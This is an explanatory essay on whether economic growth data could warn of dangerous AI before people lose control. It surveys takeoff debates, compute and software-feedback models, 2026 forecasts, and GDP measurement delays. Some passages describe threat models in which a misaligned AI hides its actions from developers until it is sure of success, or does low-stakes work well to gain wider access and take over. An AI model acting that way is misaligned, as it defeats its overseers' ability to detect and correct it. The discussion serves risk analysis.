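He thinks growth depends more on rules and institutions than on technology. He argues that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so AI that designs one in an hour makes little difference. Countries could greatly raise output by opening their borders and building more houses, but the law stops them, and he expects it to stop AI from building houses too. On this view, growth stays ordinary until AI can overcome these institutions by itself, and AI that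 can do that is already dangerous.

Yudkowsky also denies that slightly weaker AI would have slightly smaller effects, and he rejects Christiano's explanation of the gulf between chimpanzees and humans. He replied that evolution didn't select humans for science either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also build nuclear plants. So a modest change in design can add many abilities at once, and AI developers could find such a change before weaker AI has had time to spread through the economy.

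Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 more, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 22,000 in the first case and rises by about the same factor in the second. Christiano is right that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, but Yudkowsky thinks the gap might be only a month or an hour.

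A misaligned AI's behavior may also have a threshold. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its developers, it has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it, but once it is confident of hiding everything, it can act. A small improvement in ability could therefore change its behavior completely, without a smaller takeover attempt first to warn anyone.

According to a summary of Yudkowsky's position that he endorsed, the four-year criterion can be met only if many conditions hold at once. AI that can double output must be possible before AI that can end the world, and superintelligence must not arrive within four years, either through that AI or by another path. People must choose to develop the weaker AI and use it for a wide range of economic purposes, and regulators must let them. If there were six such conditions, each with an independent 80%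 chance, the chance of all six would be 26%.

The conditions aren't independent, though. AI that could double output would be so profitable that people would have strong reasons to build it, use it and lobby for permission. Yudkowsky's scenario also has several conditions, since AI has to cross the threshold early, avoid detection and then defeat everyone. Christiano put the probability of a world like the one Yudkowsky described at 10–20%. Since then, AI has improved gradually, which fits Christiano's view, but world growth has stayed ordinary, which fits Yudkowsky's.

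### AI research before the rest of the economy

People could lose control before growth accelerates even if AI never makes a sudden jump. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI capabilities rise smoothly with "effective compute", meaning the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. As AI becomes able to do more of the chip and algorithm design, effective compute grows faster.

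Davidson measures takeoff from the time AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the time it could do all of them. "Readily" means profitably and with less than a year of setup work. His best guess was that doing all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20%. Takeoff would then last 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold each year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold each year. Davidson thought both rates were possible.

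AI research is automated early in this model because developers have plenty of computer code to train AI on and the work needs little contact with the physical world. AI researchers also know their own tasks best, and they can use AI without finding customers or satisfying many regulators. Davidson expected that when AI could do 20% of tasks across the economy, it might do 20–40% of the tasks in AI research and speed up that research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The speed-up would grow as AI took over more of the research, and in his simulations this feedback made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

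These were his probabilities in 2023, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff takes less than | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research only | Tasks across the economy, if such AI is much easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower when measured within AI research because the measurement starts earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, AI research is already moving faster. Davidson stressed that his numbers were not robust, and he thought AI was unlikely to be able to do all cognitive tasks before 2030.

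Davidson expected output to follow much more slowly. If AI was aligned, he thought its actual use would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. Workers would resist, governments would be cautious, and companies might use their best systems to build better ones before selling them. He did expect companies to sell something along the way to fund more research. Misaligned AI might not wait for customers or regulators. Its effect on the world could jump when the systems realized that together they could disempower humanity.

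### Whether better software alone is enough

New chip plants take years to build, so Forethought asked what would happen if AI could do all AI research but the stock of chips stayed fixed. In its toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two researchers.

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so an infinite number of them would take only 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Real software would reach physical limits before that, but until it did, progress would keep accelerating as long as each doubling needed less than twice as many papers as the last.

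Forethought expresses this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With *r* = 3, the next ones take 19, 12 and 8 days. With *r* = 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. In either case, AI would improve enormously in the time it takes to publish only a few quarterly GDP figures.

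Forethought estimated from the history of AI software that *r* was between 1 and 4. It lowered the range to 0.5–2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments. It also considered that training a new model can take months. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time.

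The shortage of computing power for experiments is a more serious objection. Progress can continue if AI researchers can make up for the shortage by choosing and designing experiments better, but otherwise millions of them will be waiting for the same chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, adding researchers can keep raising research output, but if it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits how far output can rise.

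Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their baseline model, which compares staff with raw computing power, gave 2.58, so the two replace each other easily. Their other model compares staff with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Neither result is reliable. Because they lacked data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, which made the number of large experiments practically constant.

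Later work has left the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. Both have to improve quickly for progress to become self-sustaining. Efficient AI that can do only some of the tasks has to wait for people to do the rest, while inefficient AI that can do them all can't do enough of each. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations, and the results were split mainly because nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it doesn't resolve the bottleneck objection.

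Even if AI research accelerates by itself, output may not. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the broader work that raises output. They estimated that the feedback in AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger. The possibility of such narrow progress supports Kokotajlo's claim that economic growth and AI progress can diverge. But an AI that is good only at improving algorithms would also be less likely to take over, because it might not be able to persuade officials or win a war. For people to lose control without any sign in output, AI would need skills broad enough to gain power while businesses were still making little use of them.

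### Forecasts in November 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect most of this to happen very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026), all the forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

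The main reason was that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated how much AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. The forecasters extended several trends, including researchers' reports of how much AI helps them and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. These simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The median was somewhat later when they added a condition about how fast progress had been in May.

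The group's forecast dates have moved a good deal. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecasts. The November revision came less than three months later. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report.

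On the measures they could check, progress in 2025 was slower than their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put it at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The November forecast also relies heavily on one evaluator's estimate for one company, and the forecasters warned that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors. The exact dates therefore deserve little weight, but a revision this large in three months shows how suddenly the outlook can change.

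If the forecasters are even roughly right, there is little time for growth data to serve as a warning. Suppose AI that can do all white-collar work arrives at the end of 2027, and that weaker systems haven't already sped up growth. If adoption takes a year, detecting the faster growth takes half a year and responding takes another year, people would finish responding in mid-2030. The forecasters place the danger much earlier. They say AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would put people in an extremely bad position. A company could do that in 2027, before it had sold the system to anyone.

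## The case that growth stays moderate even with very capable AI

Christiano and Kokotajlo both think AI could eventually make the economy grow very fast, but they disagree about whether people would still be in control by then. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and find 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. Moll has bet that US output per person will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033.

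They were responding to much higher forecasts from the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. If Moll and Imas are right, AI could become dangerous before growth gets that high, so anyone waiting for such growth as a warning might not get one in time.

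### Levels before growth rates

Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. Twice as rich seems like a lot, but it takes only 4.7% a year, because 1.047^15 is about 2. Higher rates soon give extraordinary results:

| Annual growth | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
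| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Growth would also take time to speed up. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, output would have to grow 6.1% a year for the next ten to double by year 15.

The intuition that very fast growth is implausible is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it isn't evidence about AI, because people who have lived with 2% growth will doubt any large multiple of it. In a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy (*The Great Inflection?*), the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu points out that China, South Korea and Singapore all had periods of double-digit growth. However, those countries were catching up with richer ones and could adopt technology that already existed.

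### Bottlenecks

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. Normally, each added machine raises output by less than the last, because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines can replace the workers, that limit disappears. But they argue that explosive growth needs five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it, no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value, and explosive technological progress from automated research.

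The speed of automation matters because automating a given set of tasks raises output only once. Suppose machines take over three-quarters of all tasks and all workers move to the remaining quarter. Output can then quadruple, by Amdahl's law. Growth averages 15% a year if the change takes ten years, but 4.7% if it takes 30.

Clancy thinks history supports the case for moderate growth. He describes a model in which machines take over 1% of the tasks involved in innovation each year, which frees 1% of the workforce to help with the rest. But innovation gets harder, so each task needs 1% more work every year. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. This roughly matches the twentieth century, when machines took over unloading ships, assembling goods and doing calculations without any lasting acceleration in growth. Besiroglu replied that each of those machines automated a small part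 of production and required expensive changes around it, while AI that can do whatever people can do could take over many tasks at once.

Even fast automation may not raise growth for long if people stop spending much on what it makes cheap. Take an invented economy with two sectors, digital services and personal care. Digital services start with 20% of spending, and each worker in them produces 50% more every year. Care workers produce only 1% more. Growth in total output is then

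(digital share of spending × 50%) + (care share of spending × 1%).

Suppose people buy more digital services as they get cheaper, but not enough more to keep spending on them constant (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Workers and spending then move into care:

| Year | Digital share of spending | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 2.6% |
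| 20 | 0.5% | 1.2% |

By year 20, a digital worker produces more than 3,000 times as much as at the start, but almost all spending goes to care, so overall growth depends mainly on how fast care grows. Total output has risen by about 90%, an average of 3.2% a year.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because growth starts above 10%. A boom can still happen before a bottleneck ends it, and the boom is larger if AI automates more of the economy at the start. If people kept spending 20% of their money on digital services, growth would stay at 10.8%. In Epoch AI's model, growth could exceed 20% once AI had automated just 30% of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30% required automating close to 50–70% of them.

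As care took up more of people's spending, investors would also have more to gain from automating it. Besiroglu expects growth to surge once the last bottleneck tasks are automated, as Amdahl's law implies. For a warning system, a long delay followed by a surge would be worse than steady acceleration, because growth would look ordinary while AI became very capable.

Some bottlenecks might be permanent. Imas told the Dwarkesh Podcast that scarcity could persist in a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. Better machines can't replace people in services that customers buy for the human involvement.

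A lack of buyers could also hold back growth. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that workers are also customers, so an economy based on mass-market production must eventually decline if automation takes away their incomes. Machine owners could buy or invest more instead, but firms would invest only if they expected demand for the output.

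The condition about cyber incidents complicates using growth as a warning sign. If AI-driven attacks destroyed enough value, dangerous AI would slow growth, and people watching for an acceleration would be looking for a change in the wrong direction.

### Growth after full automation

Bottlenecks of this kind matter while some work still needs people. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, argues that measured growth could stay slow even after machines do all the work, because people might shift their spending to new goods.

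In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined an economy in which people consume only horses, which provide transport, milk and hides. Doubling the number of horses would always double measured output, but no number of horses would give people the standard of living of a middle-class American today. Much of the historical gain in living standards came from new kinds of goods, and a single growth rate can't fully describe that gain.

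Suppose robots do all work, and production of everything that exists today grows by 30% a year. Someone then invents a treatment that greatly extends life, and people spend 95% of their income on it, although its production grows by only 1% a year. People are better off with the treatment, since they choose to buy it, but measured growth falls from 30% to about 2.5% (0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1), which is close to today's rate.

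Trammell doesn't think this outcome is especially likely. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI would probably raise growth above 10% eventually. But he concludes that radical technological change doesn't guarantee rapid growth, and that growth forecasts are a worse proxy for forecasts of existential risk than he used to argue.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models what different kinds of AI progress would do to the US economy by 2030. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (such as management, professional, sales and office jobs) and those in all other occupations. In the model, AI directly affects only the cognitive group, which has about 62% of workers.

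The effect on total factor productivity depends on how many tasks AI can help with or do, how often people use it for them, and how much it saves each time:

TFP gain ≈ labor's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of those done with AI × gain per task.

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The last factor, 0.45, is the gain per task in logarithms, which means productivity rises by 57%. Output rises further because AI makes capital more profitable, so investors build more of it.

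| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of total income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
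| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the 30% of tasks done with AI make up almost half of today's cognitive work. AI more than doubles productivity on those tasks and does 90% of them without a worker. Workers used to earn about 16% of all income from the automated tasks (0.6 × 0.30 × 0.90), and that income now goes to capital. Because AI makes these tasks cheaper, spending on them shrinks to about 11% of income, which would leave workers with 49%. Demand for capital then raises its return, and the labor share falls to 45%.

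Total pay hardly changes, however, because workers receive a smaller share of a much larger economy (0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60). In this scenario workers as a group could buy roughly as much as without AI, which makes Ford's decline less likely. But the model leaves out shortages of demand, so this result doesn't rule that decline out.

The extreme scenario also suggests that double-digit growth doesn't need all of Moll and Imas's conditions. Explosive technological progress plays almost no part in it, because the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Growth reaches 15% mainly because investors build much more capital and people adopt AI very quickly, with adoption rising from 10% of the tasks it could affect in mid-2026 to 60% in 2030. A long list of conditions, like this one or Yudkowsky's for a four-year doubling, can make an outcome look less likely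 than it is.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the extreme one doesn't show that such growth is likely. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Some economists who reviewed the work regarded it as a thought experiment. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound.

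Task-based models like this one can also get the timing wrong. Trammell gave Epoch AI an example he had heard from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI. Mishkin had to write him an email and then discuss it with him on a call. A language model could have written the email, but she would have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. A model that counts tasks would predict a gain from automating the email, but there would be none until AI could handle the call as well. Trammell concludes that AI's effects on growth could come later and more suddenly than such models predict.

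Even the extreme scenario would give little warning by the standards of the earlier debate. At its 2030 growth rate, US output would take four and a half years to double, which is still too slow to meet Christiano's four-year criterion for the world. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios also appears after 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. An economy on the extreme path would still look much like one on the modest path that year.

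### What economists forecast

The largest survey of expert opinion points to modest growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a study involving the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but US growth to be only 2.5% a year. Standard forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

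The study also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the forecasts for 2050 as growth of 3.5% a year and about 10 million fewer jobs. US growth was 2.4% in 2025 and reached 4.7% in 1999, during the dot-com boom. So the experts expected growth even with AI this capable to be no faster than in an ordinary boom.

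The Forecasting Research Institute reports several of the economists' reasons. Money spent on data centers and computing might not raise GDP until productivity improved. Aging populations, trade wars and political instability could offset some of the gains. Some economists also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none had before.

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the Anthropic Institute's model, has also produced one of the lowest forecasts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate AI will raise output by 4% by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. That is less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year to 2040. They attribute the slow growth to "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else, as care does in the two-sector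 example.

Other estimates are far higher. Wachter and Wachter calculate scenarios in which AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative growth by 2030. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), written by a skeptic of radical change, suggests that the two sides may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their starting assumptions. An economist who starts from a century of steady 2% growth needs very strong evidence to forecast 20%. The forecasts vary too widely to establish that growth will stay moderate, but they show that many people expect it to, even if AI becomes very capable.

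### Ordinary growth as evidence of safety

If growth would probably stay moderate whether or not AI was dangerous, moderate growth provides almost no evidence about the danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is already dangerous. They give growth a 95% chance of staying below 5% if AI is dangerous and a 97% chance if it isn't. If growth stays below 5%, they should lower their estimate of the danger only to 19.7%.

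Under the Anthropic Institute's formula, a weak AI in fairly common use and a powerful one that people rarely use can look the same in growth statistics. In the modest scenario, AI affects a fifth of all tasks and people use it for a fifth of those, or 4% of all tasks. If AI could do every cognitive task, 62% of the total, but people used it for only one in 15 of them, that would also be about 4% of all tasks. With the same gain per task, total factor productivity would rise by about the same amount.

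A forecast of moderate growth does not imply that AI will be safe. Korinek and colleagues deliberately leave out catastrophic risks. Gizmodo noted the omission and quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%.

### Whether slow adoption limits the danger

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. They also distinguish AI's capabilities from its power to affect the world, and argue that safety depends mainly on controlling that power.

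Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even if AI can do amazing things, it won't have an economic impact if nobody uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to danger. An AI can't run a power grid or approve bank transfers unless someone connects it to the grid or the bank. Before doing so, a sensible operator tries it on work where failure would do little harm, and an AI that badly misunderstands its instructions should fail there. Operators can also restrict its permissions, monitor it and keep a way to shut it off, and defenders can use AI against AI-driven attacks.

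If this is right, growth is a better indicator than Kokotajlo thinks. The caution that keeps AI from raising output would also keep it away from important decisions, so ordinary growth would suggest that people had not yet given AI much power. AI would have to spread through the economy before it became dangerous, and output would probably accelerate as it spread. Of the two economies that do 4% of tasks with AI, the one with the powerful system might then be only slightly more dangerous.

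But an AI doesn't need to be widely adopted across the economy to gain power. If an AI company with 5,000 employees handed all their work to AI, it would automate about one in 34,000 American jobs. Economic output would hardly change, but AI would be designing its own successors. Most of the takeover routes Kokotajlo describes involve a few institutions, including AI developers, governments and armies. Some of these have strong competitive reasons to adopt AI before hospitals or banks do.

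Trials on low-stakes work also catch incompetence more reliably than deception. A capable misaligned AI could do the work well to gain more access, and an AI that could break into computer systems might not need anyone to give it access. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can find and fix, so their reassuring conclusion depends partly on detection methods keeping up with the AI.

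If growth is moderate because machines can't do most physical work, AI is not yet self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, so a rational AI would be less likely to kill everyone because it would still need human workers. This need gives people much less protection against an AI that controls a government or a few large companies, because people would keep doing the physical work and the economy could keep growing at 3% a year.

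## How long official statistics take to register a change

If AI speeds up growth before people lose control of it, four delays would still keep analysts from seeing the change in official statistics right away. Firms take time to adopt AI, agencies take time to publish figures, the figures may miss part of what AI produces, and analysts need time to tell a new trend from an ordinary good year. Only the last delay reliably gets shorter when growth accelerates more.

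### Adoption and the productivity J-curve

American cities got their first power stations in the early 1880s, but electricity did not raise factory productivity much until the 1920s, after firms had rebuilt their plants around electric motors. Computers took about half as long. Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity* describes roughly two decades of slow productivity growth after 1973, even as computers and electronic communications spread. Growth recovered in the mid-1990s, and Nordhaus (2002) attributes at least part of the recovery to the information technology industries. The economist Robert Gordon argued at the time that productivity growth had not improved outside the computer industry, once corrected for the business cycle and changes in measurement. The lag is only a rough guide to AI, since the computers of 1995 could do far more than those of 1973.

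Part of the delay may be an accounting effect. Firms that adopt a major new technology also have to invest in things like training and reorganizing work, which national accounts measure poorly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that official statistics therefore understate productivity growth while firms are making these investments and overstate it when the investments pay off.

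Measured productivity can fall while a firm is adopting AI. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. For one year, ten employees stop their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured output per worker falls by 10%, although the ten have built a system worth $1 million. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the system raises sales to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22%, while the true gain is 10%.

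On past evidence, this effect is far too small to hide explosive growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure after adjusting for investments related to computer hardware and software. In the 2018 version of the paper, they put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004, so it widened by only about 0.35 percentage points a year. They also found that AI's own effect on measured productivity was still small but growing.

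### Publication and revision

The BEA publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then updates it at about 60 and 90 days. According to BEA (2026), quarterly figures for personal income, which includes wages, follow the same schedule. The BLS publishes labor productivity within 40 days. Both agencies keep revising their figures for years as tax records and other slow sources come in, or as methods change.

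BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) and, for productivity, Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, give the size of the later revisions. These are averages in percentage points, ignoring direction:

| Quarterly growth in | First published after | Revision in the first few months | Revision in the long run |
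|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 30 days | 0.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Labor productivity | 40 days | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Personal income | 30 days | 0.4 | – |

Revisions of this size would hardly matter if growth were 30%, but they can hide a change of one or two percentage points. According to the BEA, early GDP figures correctly show whether growth is above, near or below trend only about 78% of the time. Quartz (2026) reported that the BLS cut its estimate of productivity growth for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3% within a month.

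Early official figures also hid the start of the 1990s recovery in productivity growth. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the figures available to economists at the time. In January 1997, official data put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.7%, which looked like a slowdown. Two years later, the figure for 1996 had been revised to 2.5%.

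Official figures sometimes come out late. A 43-day government shutdown delayed the US productivity release for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, according to The Productivity Institute.

### Why GDP can miss AI output

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so they need to know how fast prices are falling. Suppose spending on AI services rises 2.4-fold in a year while the price of a given quality of service falls by 94%. Customers then get 40 times as much. If the official index shows prices falling by only 25%, measured output rises just 3.2-fold. The first three figures are close to what Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate for the United States. They note that official price declines of 20–30% a year are exceptional even in fast-moving industries such as semiconductors.

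Measured growth also depends on the weight given to AI. Suppose an economy spends 0.5% of its money on AI services. The next year, their price falls by 80%, people use ten times as much, and nothing else changes. Total output has risen by 4.5% at the old prices, but by only 0.9% at the new prices. The BEA averages the two methods, which gives 2.7%. Fixing the weights at old prices would therefore exaggerate AI's contribution in this case, but a fixed list of products from before AI services went on sale would leave them out. Similarly, Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that the official US price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 points a year because it left out cellular service.

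Much AI output is an input to other products, like artwork used in wedding invitations. If an insurer uses AI to settle claims in an hour instead of a week, but sells the same policies at the same price, GDP doesn't change. Free chatbots also add nothing to GDP through sales.

Even the AI output that GDP includes is hard to identify. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out that the tables behind US GDP have no category just for AI, although they are detailed enough to separate three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. In *Review of "Making AI Count"*, the economist Carol Corrado (2025) notes that industry statistics still group software producers with newspaper and book publishers, and that companies now build AI into older products such as Microsoft Office.

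Poor categories make it harder to establish that AI caused an acceleration, but they wouldn't prevent total output from rising. Corrado similarly notes that total factor productivity captures the cost reductions AI brings about without showing how AI achieved them.

### Separate accounts for AI

Korinek and McKelvey avoided these categories by starting from electricity use. They combined projections of data centers' power use with data on which AI chips were installed to estimate hours of chip time. They then multiplied those hours by rental prices, which gave $219 billion of US spending on AI computing in 2025, up from $90 billion in 2024. A separate estimate based on chip sales was broadly similar.

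Since companies publish little about how they use their chips, the two economists assumed that half the computing went into developing models and half into running them. For running models, they tracked the lowest price at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. These prices fell by about 97% a year, but newer models wrote longer answers, so the effective fall was 94%. For developing models, they used an earlier finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by about two-thirds a year.

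They then imagined that all this activity took place on an island that imports electricity and human labor and exports AI services. The GDP of this island is what they call "AI GDP":

| US AI GDP in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| AI services | 164 |
| Model development, counted as investment | 110 |
| Electricity | −12 |
| Labor | −11 |
| Total | 251 |

The total is similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines, and it grew by about 145% in 2025 in money terms. Adjusted for falling prices, it grew by roughly 2,660%, or nearly 28-fold, after growing by 2,600% in 2024.

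If all these improvements had passed straight into final products, they would have added about 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey regard this as an upper bound, because nobody knows how much the improvements were worth to the businesses that used them. They don't claim that the present errors change the headline figures much.

One proposal is to start with a "satellite account" for AI, a supplementary table like the one the BEA has made for the digital economy, which would leave official GDP unchanged. AI GDP would be a more radical addition, and more useful if AI came to do much of the work people do now. At present, growth in AI output mostly makes AI cheaper. If AI became a close substitute for workers, its price might stop falling so fast, and productive capacity that had barely shown up in GDP could then raise measured growth abruptly.

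The estimate relies on strong assumptions, including stable profit margins at AI companies. The blog Conversable Economist raises the more basic problem that users may value extra speed and power much less beyond a certain point, so a twentyfold rise in quality-adjusted output needn't mean a twentyfold rise in value. If nobody will pay more for the improvement, it may matter little to the economy.

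An AI could matter for safety even if customers would pay little for it, since its ability to break into computer systems doesn't depend on its price. AI GDP would be a poor alarm for that kind of danger. The price index leaves out each new performance level until the month after it appears, to keep its arrival from inflating the figures. Growth in AI GDP therefore comes largely from more computing and from existing abilities getting cheaper, so a model with a new dangerous ability might hardly change it.

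Diane Coyle, an economist who specializes in measurement, had already argued that the cost of computing had fallen substantially faster than any official price index showed, and that official technology statistics generally came too late to guide decisions (Coyle, 2024). Both points support the case for better AI accounts. But in a later paper that Corrado reviews, Coyle and J.L. Poquiz also call for measures of AI's unpriced value, the better results it brings in other industries, and how it changes people's use of time. AI GDP includes free chatbots because it starts from computing rather than sales. However, it measures what data centers produce and gives little information about what people gain from that output.

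Creating official accounts for AI will also take time. Highfill and colleagues, who work at the BEA, say that changing government data collection to isolate AI would take many years, although private data could fill some of the gaps. If forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are even roughly right, official AI accounts would probably arrive too late to serve as a warning.

### Telling a new trend from noise

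Growth varies from year to year for many reasons, so analysts need enough data to be confident that the trend has changed. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of *s* points a year, and the trend rises by *d* points. After *n* years, average growth since the change has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. If analysts wait until the average is two standard errors above the old trend, they need *d* = 2*s*/√*n*, which gives

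*n* = (2*s*/*d*)².

Doubling the size of the rise cuts the time needed to detect it to a quarter. With *s* = 1.5, a 1-point rise takes nine years to detect and a 3-point rise takes one year. A 10-point rise takes about a month, if the data are ideal and arrive continuously.

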